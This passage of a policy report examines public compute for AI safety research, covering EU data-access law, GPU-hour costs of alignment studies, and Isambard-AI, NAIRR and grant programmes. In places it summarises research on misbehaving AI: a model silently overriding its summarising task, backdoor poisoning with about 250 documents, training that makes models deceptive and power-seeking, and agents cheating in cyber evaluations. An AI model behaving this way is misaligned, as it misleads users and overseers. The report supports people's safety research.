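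Good design can address many of these concerns, and a public programme could pay the developer for GPU-hours and engineers' time. But design won't ease a developer's fear of embarrassment or its lawyers' reluctance to let an outsider count cases of harm. A developer with those worries can always cite security instead, and outsiders will struggle to tell which reason is real.

### A legal right to data

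The European Union already requires large social media companies to share data with researchers. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must give vetted researchers the data they need to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health.

A researcher applies to a national regulator, often the Irish one, because many of the companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, show that she can protect the data, and make her results publicly available free of charge. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide access. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger security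 or confidential information, including trade secrets, and it must propose an alternative. Unlike in METR's arrangement, the researcher chooses the question and the company doesn't choose the researcher.

The Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, but researchers could not request non-public data until 29 October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect. Platforms had an earlier, weaker duty to let researchers use publicly available data, and the Commission had trouble enforcing even that. In October 2025 it provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made such data too burdensome to obtain, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Companies had been slow to comply even though the law allows fines of up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

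Article 40 has two gaps for AI safety research. It covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates the service as a very large platform or search engine, and it deals with data, so it offers no obvious route to running experiments on a model's weights. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model for its own evaluation and appoint outside experts to help, but it does not let researchers apply for access to study their own questions.

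A law that combined the two would need a much narrower exception for trade secrets than Article 40 has. A social media company can hand over records of what its users saw without explaining how it built the service, but an AI developer could plausibly claim that its training data, its methods and most of its internal measurements are secrets, and would have a strong incentive to do so. Usage data would be easier to start with, because a count of how often a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice reveals very little about how the developer trained it.

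## How much alignment and evaluation research an allocation can pay for

A 10,000-hour Gateway award on Isambard-AI could run about nine interpretability studies similar in size to work published this autumn, but it would provide only half the compute needed to train one small language model from scratch. How much a safety team can do with an allocation depends mostly on the size of the model and the amount of text it has to process.

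### Running a very large model

The largest open-weight models have around a trillion weights, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. *System Specifications*, published by BriCS, the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI, lists 96 gigabytes of GPU memory per chip and four chips per node. Three nodes would hold the weights with 152 gigabytes to spare. That is tight because each conversation also needs memory while the model is answering, so a careful team would plan for four nodes, or 16 chips.

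Sixteen chips use 10,000 GPU-hours in 625 hours, or 26 days. A Gateway award lasts three months, so the team could run the model for about two days a week. The largest regular award, 1.4 million hours, would keep ten copies running all year.

Twenty-six days is plenty for tests with short answers. If the 16 chips together generate 2,000 tokens a second across many simultaneous conversations, an evaluator could collect 100,000 answers of 500 tokens each in seven hours, using about 110 GPU-hours. She could run the test 90 times before the award ran out.

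### Training from scratch

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. Isambard-AI's chips can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision that developers usually use for training. Programs never reach that peak, so suppose a team manages 40 per cent of it. The largest award then gives:

1.4 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

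2 × 10^24 ÷ (6 × 70 billion weights) ≈ 4.8 trillion tokens

The team could therefore train a model with 70 billion weights on 4.8 trillion tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so the award would provide roughly a third of the compute needed to train the 70-billion-weight version.

The largest British award provides far too little computing to train a current frontier model. By the same formula, the largest Llama 3.1, from July 2024, took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, 18 times what the award provides. All of Isambard-AI, working on nothing else for a year, could train that model almost twice. Developers rarely publish figures for newer models, but Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that the computing used to train notable models has doubled roughly every five months. If the largest training runs have kept to that pace since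 Llama 3.1, they now take about 2 × 10^27 operations, a thousand times the largest British award. This is a crude extrapolation, but even if it is five times too high, no public allocation comes close.

The 40 per cent is also a little high. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 6.9-billion-weight model that differed only in how their training text portrayed AI systems. Training each version on 550 billion tokens took about 20,000 chip-hours on H100s, the type of chip in Isambard-AI. That is 32 per cent of the peak, which would reduce the 4.8 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion.

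Less experienced teams do much worse. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) timed the training of several models on typical university hardware. For untuned programs, estimates that assumed the chips always ran at peak speed were six times too optimistic. At a sixth of peak speed, the largest award would cover only 2 trillion tokens.

Safety researchers can often avoid training a whole model. Tice and colleagues found that changing the text in only the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. By their figures, that stage would take about 1,800 GPU-hours, so a team that started from an existing model could run it five times on a Gateway award.

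A project that needs few GPU-hours may still need many chips at once. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-weight model on a further 600 million tokens in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. By the formula, this takes only about 300 GPU-hours. But training usually takes around 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the program also stores corrections and running averages. A model of this size therefore needs at least 20 of Isambard-AI's chips, and the 550-billion-weight model in the same study needs at least 92. A laboratory with four chips of its own could not start either job.

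### What published studies used

Most alignment studies are much smaller than this. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) searched six open-weight models for patterns of activity that correspond to 1,036 pairs of concepts, such as honesty and deception. They paid about $500 to generate two million short stories illustrating the concepts, then used 122 GPU-hours to run the stories through the models and find the patterns. They then added each pattern to a model's activity while it was writing, to see whether its answers became more honest or more deceptive. This took 957 GPU-hours because they repeated the test at many layers and several strengths. Grading took another 19 GPU-hours, for a total of 1,098.

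*Latent Introspection* (2026) tested whether models can detect when a researcher has inserted a concept into their activations. The main experiments, on a model with 32 billion weights, took about 75 GPU-hours, and repeating them on two models of about 70 billion weights took 51 more. The whole project used about 600 GPU-hours because the team also ran preliminary experiments and tests that it left out of the paper.

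Fine-tuning small models can take even less compute. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports 153 GPU-hours on older A100 chips for all its experiments. The experiments in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) ran on a single GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory, as much as one Isambard-AI chip has.

| Study | Work | GPU-hours | How many 10,000 hours would cover |
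|---|---|---|---|
| *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* | Fine-tuning for alignment | 153 | 65 |
| *Latent Introspection* | Interpretability, including discarded tests | 600 | 16 |
| Scherbakov and colleagues | Interpretability, six models | 1,098 | 9 |
| Tice and colleagues | Training one small model from scratch | 20,000 | Half |

The chips differ, so the comparison is approximate. Published totals can also be too low. In *Latent Introspection*, the final experiments made up only a fifth of the computing. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared 140 papers with survey answers from their first authors, and found that 46 per cent of those authors had used more GPUs than their papers stated. An applicant who bases her request on someone else's paper should probably multiply its figure by five unless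 it includes failed runs. Even multiplied by five, Scherbakov and colleagues' study would take 5,500 hours and fit comfortably within a Gateway award.

### Why agent evaluations are getting more expensive

An agent evaluation gives a model a long task, such as breaking into a simulated network, and lets it work until it succeeds or reaches a token limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a cybersecurity task the strongest models could complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt to 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. An evaluator who had only enough compute for the lower limit would have badly underestimated how dangerous the models were.

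AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. One of its simulated attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens. As models improve, evaluators have to set longer tasks to find out what the models can't do, so useful tests need more tokens.

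AISI has tested this relationship only in cybersecurity and software. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. On a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the usual limit.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind these results, describes 71 cyber tasks with five attempts at each. At 50 million tokens per attempt, testing one model could take up to 17.75 billion tokens. If an evaluator ran the same tests on a trillion-weight open model with a Gateway award, her 16 chips would have to process about 7,900 tokens a second to finish in time. That is probably achievable, because most of an agent's tokens are earlier text fed back in as input, which a model processes faster than it generates new text. At the same speed, the old limit of 2.5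 million tokens per attempt would have used 500 GPU-hours instead of 10,000. Both figures are maximums, since an attempt ends early if the agent succeeds.

Five attempts may also be too few. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of completing a task on each attempt, it will fail all five about a third of the time, and the evaluator may conclude that it can't do the task at all. She would need 14 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success, which would take almost three times as much compute.

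Evaluators of closed models pay the developer instead of using GPU-hours. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March, gives an average cost of about $10 per attempt with the 50-million-token limit, and a maximum below $60. At that average, 355 attempts would cost about $3,600. A small non-profit could afford that for one model, but not easily for every new model from every developer. An AIRR award would not cover these costs because it includes no money.

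Some of the increase is avoidable. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which stops testing where the results are already precise and continues where they are uncertain. AISI is also trying to use tests that need little compute to predict how a model would perform with a high limit. If that works, evaluators could reserve the compute-heavy attempts for models that seem close to a dangerous ability.

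### What academics already have

Surveys of the hardware researchers already have help show how much difference an award makes. In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues asked 50 academic AI researchers what hardware they could use for an experiment. The typical answer was four GPUs for a few days. Of those who replied, 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing, and 66 per cent rated their satisfaction with their university's machines at three out of five or lower. Some waited two or three days for a GPU, and longer before conference deadlines. The survey was small, and the team recruited people by word of mouth and social media, so it may have attracted researchers with complaints.

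Nobody seems to have replaced it, since Allen and Taufer still relied on it in November 2026. Newer evidence comes mostly from published papers. Hao and colleagues found a median of four GPUs in papers accepted between 2022 and 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers on language processing. Among papers from 2025 that reported how many GPUs they used, only 11.7 per cent used nine or more. The median paper's hardware was nearly 14 times as powerful as in 2020, because researchers had newer chips and more often used three to eight of them.

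Papers are a biased source because they leave out the experiments that researchers gave up for lack of hardware. Many also omit the number of GPUs. Still, about four GPUs is normal in the survey and in both studies.

A typical academic's four GPUs provide about 8,800 GPU-hours over three months, so a Gateway award gives her little more than she already has. Its main advantage is that she can use many GPUs at once. She could run the trillion-weight model on 16 GPUs or use the whole award in 39 hours on 256, neither of which she could do with her own four. The open access call's minimum of 50,000 GPU-hours makes a bigger difference, since her own GPUs would take well over a year to provide that much.

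The benefit is larger for researchers with no GPUs, but they use public machines less. Between 2014 and 2023, 71 per cent of the users of America's national research computers worked at universities in the top category for research, according to Allen and Taufer. Researchers at smaller institutions often teach more and get less help with applications.

### Queues, deadlines and unfamiliar chips

Isambard-AI's users submit programs as jobs, which wait in a queue until chips are free. Each job can run for at most 24 hours, according to BriCS's *Job scheduling*, so that long jobs don't block everyone else and staff can install security updates. A training program can save its progress and continue in the next job. Running a model for others to query is harder. The trillion-weight model would have to restart at least 26 times during a Gateway award and might wait in the queue each time. An agent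 that needed more than a day for a task would have to save the state of its simulated network as well as its own progress.

Researchers who want to work with a model directly can use up to 16 GPUs from a small reserved pool for up to eight hours at a time. BriCS counts each hour on one of these GPUs as 1.5 GPU-hours, so an eight-hour session with the trillion-weight model on 16 GPUs uses 192 GPU-hours of an allocation. A Gateway award would cover 52 such sessions.

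Moving an evaluation to Isambard-AI can also take engineering time, because its main processors use the ARM design and won't run programs built for the more common x86 design. Docker, a popular tool for packaging the simulated computers that agents work in, isn't available either. BriCS's *How Isambard works* recommends a substitute that can convert Docker packages, but the team would still have to rebuild any package that contains x86 programs. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who leads the Bristol centre, told ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* that people who use a public cloud can pretty much move their code over and run it straight away. He is probably right about ordinary Python programs that use standard libraries, but a benchmark with dozens of ready-made x86 environments could take an engineer weeks to rebuild.

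A centre that hosts tests of dangerous agents has good reason to block outgoing network connections. Doing so would prevent evaluators from sending a model's answers to a closed model for grading, as many studies do and as McFadyen and colleagues did for two of their benchmarks. Scherbakov and colleagues graded answers with an open-weight model, which a team could run on the same machine without an outside connection. A blocked network also stops an agent from downloading software during a task, so the evaluator has to install everything the agent might need beforehand.

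A Gateway award is a month shorter than the median project, which Hao and colleagues found lasts 123 days. Projects lose any hours they haven't used by the end date, and BriCS cannot extend an award, so a team that needs more time has to ask UKRI. The UK government also applies usage quotas to open access projects, to spread demand, and won't accept requests to delay the start significantly. The quotas discourage an evaluator from saving most of her hours for the two weeks after a new model appears, when she would prefer to use them.

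### Are people or models scarcer than chips?

Many researchers think governments worry too much about chips. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers about this several years ago. Respondents named talent more often than computing as the factor that limited which projects they took on, and more of them had rejected a project for lack of data than for lack of computing. *Resource Democratization*, an academic version of the work, found the same pattern in more than 500 responses.

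The cost of a typical study supports them. Hao and colleagues found that a median project had four contributors. Four people working full-time for 123 days on salaries of £60,000 a year would cost about £80,000. At £2 per GPU-hour, the 1,098 hours that Scherbakov and colleagues used would cost £2,200, less than 3 per cent of the salary bill, so free computing would barely change such a team's budget.

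Early use of Isambard-AI also suggests that chips were not always the bottleneck. Almost 60 projects used about 100,000 GPU-hours on its first 168 chips between January and early June 2025, according to TechFinitive's *How the Isambard-AI supercomputer is being used*. The chips could have supplied about six times as much. However, the machine was new, and the total may leave out testing and other users.

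Engineers can also help a team get more work out of an allocation. If an engineer raised the speed of a team's software from a sixth of the chips' peak to 40 per cent, an allocation of 1.4 million hours would do the work of nearly 2 million more. At £2 an hour, those extra hours would be worth £3.9 million. O'Brien and colleagues thanked Isambard-AI's staff for help with troubleshooting. A programme planning a new machine could easily leave this kind of support out of its budget.

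Evaluation also takes a lot of reading. In one case study, AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts of agents at work, many of them dozens of pages long. One person spending half an hour on each would need two working years to read them all. Software can do much of the sorting, but someone still has to decide whether an agent solved a task or exploited a mistake in the test. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a team that looked only at the scores would have misjudged the results.

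There is also good evidence that a lack of computing limits research. In CSET's survey, the researchers who used the most computing were also the most worried about getting enough. Those who had little may have chosen projects that suited their hardware and stopped noticing what they couldn't do. Two-thirds of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents were dissatisfied with their computing resources or lukewarm about them, and most said they would run more expensive experiments if they had the machines. Three training runs for the kind of work Tice and colleagues do would cost £120,000 at £2 an hour, more than the salaries of a typical team.

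CSET's survey is also old. Fortune (2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a research leader at Nvidia, as saying that his team uses AI "very deeply" and that its main complaint is a lack of GPUs. If AI agents write the code and run the experiments, a small team can try many more ideas, each of which takes computing time to test. The agents could also do much of the work of porting programs to ARM processors. A shortage of staff would then limit safety research less than it did when CSET ran its survey, and a shortage of computing would limit it more, although people would still have to choose the questions and judge the results.

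Chen and colleagues found that papers with ten times as much hardware ranked only 3.5 percentage points higher in citations, after allowing for factors such as subject and year. This suggests that good research doesn't require a large machine. But citations are a poor measure of whether a safety test found something important, and the study can't show what researchers would have done with more chips.

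Access limits research on closed models more than compute does, because an allocation of GPU-hours doesn't include a developer's weights or records. Even work on open models may depend on closed ones. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, used credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate training text and grade answers. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) suggests that research institutions hire software engineers, and welcomes agreements that let scientists pay for model queries from their grants. Both ideas would suit safety research.

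A programme can't pay salaries with chips it already owns, but when it buys its next machine it could spend some of the money on engineers instead. At the same £2 an hour, 5 per cent of the open access call's 8 million hours is worth £800,000, enough to employ 13 engineers for a year. A few of those engineers would probably be more useful than the hours to teams that fine-tune small models or study their activations, though a team that trains models from scratch would need both.

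## Safety research done so far with public compute

NAIRR and Isambard-AI have both given computing time to safety research, but their published totals don't separate it from other work. To count it, someone has to read the project descriptions and decide which ones qualify. A workable rule is to count a project if its main question is how an AI system behaves, why it behaves that way, or how to control it. This includes alignment, interpretability, robustness and evaluation. It excludes projects that use AI to study something else and most work on privacy, even if the title includes the word "trustworthy".

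### NAIRR's first 35 projects

The U.S. Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) lists AI safety among the aims of the first round, along with deepfake detection and medical diagnosis. Universities and laboratories have described 12 of the 35 projects in some detail, and the department identifies two more, one to map permafrost and one to recognise crop pests.

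Four of these 14 clearly meet the rule. Drexel University's *Drexel Researchers Selected for Federal AI Research Pilot Program* describes an attempt to make large language models more transparent and easier to oversee with brain-inspired algorithms. NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, set out to get models that handle both images and text to follow safety rules reliably, for uses such as self-driving vehicles. A University of Utah team received 20,000 hours on Delta, a university machine in Illinois, to test whether shrinking a language model damages what it has learned. In *Mark Crovella Awarded Project from First-of-its-kind NSF Backed Program*, Thurston describes the fourth project, at Boston University, which examines whether language models absorb biases against certain groups or tend to spread extreme views.

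Another three projects are borderline. Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Projects Greenlighted in National AI Research Resource Pilot* (2024) describes research on how robots can learn goals from human feedback. That is alignment in a literal sense, although the team mostly wanted robots that work in the real world. The other two appear in Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects*. One has "reliable and secure" models in its title and the other has "trustworthy, robust" ones, but the summaries are mainly about speeding up simulations and about training models without sharing sensitive data.

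The remaining seven projects don't qualify. Besides the permafrost and pest projects, they include a model for aquatic science at Virginia Tech (2024). Vanderbilt University's *Novel approach to safeguard patient data* (2024) describes a way to protect patient data. Another team works on hospital monitoring, and another on water in mountain soils. Stony Brook University (2024) announced a project on "reliable agents" for complicated digital tasks, which is closer to making agents more capable than to checking what they do.

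Four out of 14 is 29 per cent, and the same share of the 35 would be about ten. Including the borderline cases, it would be 17 or 18. These are loose estimates, because the 14 are not a random sample and universities may publicise some subjects more readily than others. From the descriptions alone, the number could be anywhere from 4 to 28. Ten would be a modest result for a call that gave priority to safety, even with its broad definition of the term.

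Later projects are harder to classify because there are so many. NAIRR had made more than 150 awards by October 2024, according to Bates's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. Its home page showed a count of over 670 research projects in March 2026, according to a copy in Longterm Wiki's *NSF National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, and NSF now counts over 800.

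The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, which sampled NSF's computing grants from 2018 to 2022, estimates that 10 to 15 per cent of NSF's yearly AI funding in computing went to trustworthy AI. As a rough guide, the same share of 800 projects would be 80 to 120. The Federation included privacy and fairness, so a narrower definition would give fewer projects, but interest in AI safety has grown a good deal since 2022. The number of safety projects is probably closer to several dozen than to a hundred.

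NSF's publicity doesn't help much in finding safety research done with public compute. In March the home page featured a project on backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and another on security flaws in models that write code. By late April the NAIRR Pilot was featuring 12 stories on subjects such as farm robots, cervical cancer and nuclear energy, and none was mainly about safety.

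### What the American projects found

Papers are easier to trace than projects because researchers thank the programme that gave them computing time. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (October 2026) credits a NAIRR award and money from IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. It reports that alignment training can cause a language model to silently override the task it has been given. For example, a model summarising a report might soften a passage its training taught it to avoid, and the user would have no reason to suspect it. An evaluator who checked only for harmful answers would give that model a good score. The award number suggests that NAIRR approved the project in 2026, in which case the paper appeared within ten months of the award.

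*NeuronGuard* (2026), which credits two NAIRR awards, is about safeguards that survive ablation, the switching off of chosen parts of a network. Its method redistributes the safety signal inside the model, presumably so that no small group of neurons carries all of it. Safeguards of this kind matter most for open-weight models.

In a third project, researchers at the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute built Hubble, a tool for studying how and why language models memorise their training data and repeat it word for word, including personal information. The NAIRR Pilot says that its resources made the work possible. Hubble is open-source, so others can use it to study whether a model trained on medical records might reproduce them, which is a concern for UK Biobank.

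A count of NAIRR projects also misses safety research done on other public machines. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) studies how to change a model's behaviour from the inside and detect what the model is doing, which is clearly safety research. The work relied on GPUs in San Diego and Illinois, which the team reached through ACCESS. Its funders included the US Navy's research office and the Simons Foundation, a charity.

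The acknowledgements in these three papers don't name an AI developer as a funder. That is some evidence that American public compute already supports independent work on alignment, although a NAIRR award can include resources from a company.

### Isambard-AI's first year

Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects and over 4,000 users in the year from July 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. The university describes ten of the projects. Two are safety research, and AISI took part in both.

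In the first, Geodesic Research and AISI tested whether stories about dangerous AI can make a model dangerous. Each training run in this work, by Tice and colleagues, took about 20,000 GPU-hours. The team wrote made-up news stories, research articles and fiction that showed AI systems behaving well or badly, and mixed them into the models' training text. Models trained on the bad examples became more deceptive and power-seeking, while those trained on the good examples became less so.

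Positive stories had a strong effect even when they made up only 0.1 per cent of the training data. In a training run of 550 billion tokens, that would be 550 million tokens, or roughly 4,000 novels, which a language model could write fairly cheaply. A developer could therefore copy the remedy fairly easily, and the University of Bristol says OpenAI has used Geodesic's synthetic datasets in its own experiments.

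The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) carried out the second study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* calls it the largest study of data poisoning to date. In a poisoning attack, someone publishes web pages hoping that a developer will include them in a model's training data. A model trained on them learns to respond to a particular phrase by, for example, producing nonsense or leaking sensitive information.

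The team found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to attack models across a wide range of sizes. Researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data. By that reasoning, if 250 documents were enough for a small model, a model trained on 20 times as much text would need 5,000. Anyone can publish 250 web pages, though an attacker would still have to get them past any filters the developer uses.

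Both studies needed a large public machine more than most safety research does. Researchers can't change what a model learned first if they download it already trained, and they have to train models of several sizes to show that size hardly matters. But Anthropic could presumably have paid for the poisoning experiments itself, so the award may have affected who took part more than whether the work happened. Geodesic's study is probably a better example of research that would have been hard to do without public compute.

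Both studies are weak evidence of how independent researchers would do in an open call, because they had help from AISI, which has a reserved share of the British machines and the staff to support its partners. The training experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, who thanked Isambard-AI's staff for their help, bring the number of known safety studies to at least three, and the true number is surely higher. Two of the university's ten stories concern safety, but this doesn't imply that a fifth of the 1,000 projects do, because the university chose its examples for variety, including dairy cows and financial forecasts.

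The number of projects also doesn't show how much computing each one used. A team that mapped air pollution needed two days on eight GPUs, or 384 GPU-hours. A company working on dementia has access to one million GPU-hours, about 2,600 times as many. A group building language models for Welsh, Gaelic and other British languages has used over half a million, enough for 25 training runs like those by Tice and colleagues. If programmes published the GPU-hours that go to safety research each year, readers would learn more than they do from project counts.

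### Programmes built for safety research

The Alignment Project funds only alignment research. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it in July 2025 with £15 million and later raised the total to £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI judged them on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff helped the shortlisted teams improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 received funding.

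The UK AI Security Institute's *Alignment Project* awards grants of £50,000 to £1 million, averaging about £450,000. Winners can spend the money on salaries, which AIRR's free hours don't cover. The project also offers cloud computing, credits for querying models, and an AISI researcher to discuss ideas with.

Some of the winners would have had little reason to apply for a supercomputer. Economists at Yale and MIT plan to study how rules and incentives could keep advanced AI under control, and whether a system should remember or deliberately forget its dealings with users. A Stanford team wants to make the outcome of training more predictable, using an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights) whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks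 them in ordinary language. AISI's announcement describes these teams' plans, so it is too early to compare their results with those of the finished studies from Isambard-AI.

AI developers pay for a good part of the Alignment Project. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division also contributed, but the amounts aren't in AISI's announcement. The other funders include charities and public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia. The review process makes it unlikely that OpenAI could reject a proposal it disliked, but it could decline to fund another round, and a team hoping for a second grant may keep that in mind.

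Developers have a bigger role in the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up with several charities in 2023, with over $10 million in funding. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals, who share more than $5 million. Apollo Research, for example, is building monitors that detect scheming by AI agents from their outputs alone, and SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. A separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first but announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, whose founding members are the same four developers, took over. Evaluators with these grants may be entirely free to publish, but their funder now answers to the companies whose products they test.

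Microsoft also runs its own grant programme, which gives academics access to leading models. One of the programme's goals is to align AI with "shared human goals, values, and preferences", and many of its projects address problems such as false statements and lack of control.

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has instead let safety researchers use its own GPU cluster. A charity probably could not afford a cluster on the scale of Isambard-AI, which cost £225 million, so researchers would still find it difficult to train several models from scratch.

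| Programme | Who pays | Who takes part | Computing offered | Safety results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | US agencies, with in-kind gifts from companies that include OpenAI and Anthropic | Teams at US organisations | Public machines, cloud credits, model access | Several papers and tools |
| AIRR | British government | Teams at UK organisations | Public machines | At least three studies |
| Alignment Project | Governments, charities and developers, with at least a fifth from developers | Applicants from 42 countries | Cloud computing and model credits | Plans for 60 projects |
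| AI Safety Fund | Four developers and several charities | Universities, non-profits and companies | Cash grants | Plans for 11 projects |

### How much the comparison can show

The table doesn't show that public machines are better than dedicated funds at turning plans into results, because NAIRR has had almost three years to collect papers, while the Alignment Project's first grants are much newer. The count also gives the poisoning study the same weight as a benchmark that nobody used.

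The programmes also choose from different applicants. The Alignment Project accepted about 7.5 per cent of its applications. NAIRR's first call supported 35 of the 50 projects that passed review, but only American teams with their own funding could apply. If the Alignment Project's winners write better papers, the reason could be the money, the advice, the tougher competition, or that strong researchers apply where the grants are large.

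Few winners say what they would have done without their award. Joey Hejna, a doctoral student on the Stanford robot project, told Stanford HAI that the work "would not be possible" without NSF's GPU-hours. He may well be right, since his team planned to train models with billions of weights, but his statement is weak evidence because new recipients rarely say they could have managed without an award.

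The teams that narrowly missed out would be better evidence. NAIRR's first call left about 15 approved projects without computing time, and the Alignment Project turned down 41 shortlisted proposals. A funder could ask those teams two years later whether they did the research anyway, how much smaller it was and who paid. The winners probably had stronger proposals, so a fair comparison would use only teams just above and below the cutoff. With so few teams, the result would be imprecise. The random draw in AIRR's open access call could give a more reliable result if enough proposals go through it.

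*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report on an NSF workshop, recommends pilot projects that report the lessons they learned and have clear costs and benefits for both researchers and those who supply the machines. NAIRR already collects a final report from every project. The program could add a question about what the team would have done without the award, and publish the answers.

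### Safety tracks or separate programmes?

Cost is a strong argument for adding a safety track to a general resource, because the machine, the building and the engineers already exist. If the Alignment Project spent its whole £27 million on GPUs at £2 an hour, it would get 13.5 million GPU-hours, a little over a quarter of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year, and have no money left for people. A team can also use hundreds of chips on a general resource for a few days, which suits experiments like Geodesic's.

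Another argument for public compute, at least in Britain, is independence from AI companies. The government paid for the computing time on Isambard-AI, while Alignment Project grants come from a fund that OpenAI contributed to. This difference matters much more to someone testing a funder's products than to an economist studying incentives.

Supporters of separate programmes can reply that compute hours are only useful to people who know what to do with them. The Alignment Project pays salaries and helps applicants improve their plans. It found its winners in fields such as mathematics and economics, where few people would think of applying to a supercomputing centre. Its reviewers also judge projects by what they would do for alignment, while AIRR's open access reviewers don't. According to the University of Bristol, every call for Isambard-AI so far has also attracted more requests than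 it could grant.

A separate safety fund with several sponsors can lapse as easily as a safety theme in a general programme, because each sponsor has to agree to pay again. NAIRR's preference for safety faded within about two years. When AISI announced its 60 grants, it said that applications for another round would open in the summer. It now says on its website that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

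General funders can also run safety programmes. NSF has put $10.9 million into research on automated systems with precise safety limits, and its awards require tests rigorous enough to ensure that unsafe behaviour won't arise in use. This funding doesn't involve developers and it pays for people, but grant winners must still apply elsewhere for time on a large machine.

The choice depends on which kind of research lacks support. Researchers who train models from scratch need a public machine more than a new fund, while those doing theory and small experiments need salaries and informed reviewers. A combination would serve both groups, with a dedicated programme choosing the projects and paying the researchers, and the national resource supplying GPU-hours without a second scientific review. If each of the Alignment Project's 60 teams received 20,000 GPU-hours, enough for one training run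 of the size that Tice and colleagues used, the total would be 1.2 million, or about 2.5 per cent of Isambard-AI's yearly maximum. Teams that wanted to avoid cloud credits from Microsoft or Amazon would then have an alternative.

Location rules are the main obstacle. AIRR projects must take place in the UK, but the Alignment Project drew applicants from 42 countries. The Stanford team could ask NAIRR for time instead, but it would face a separate review. Winners in countries without a large public machine would still depend on the companies' credits. AISI could ask UKRI to relax the rule for its grantees, or buy them GPU-hours from a cloud company that doesn't sell its own models.
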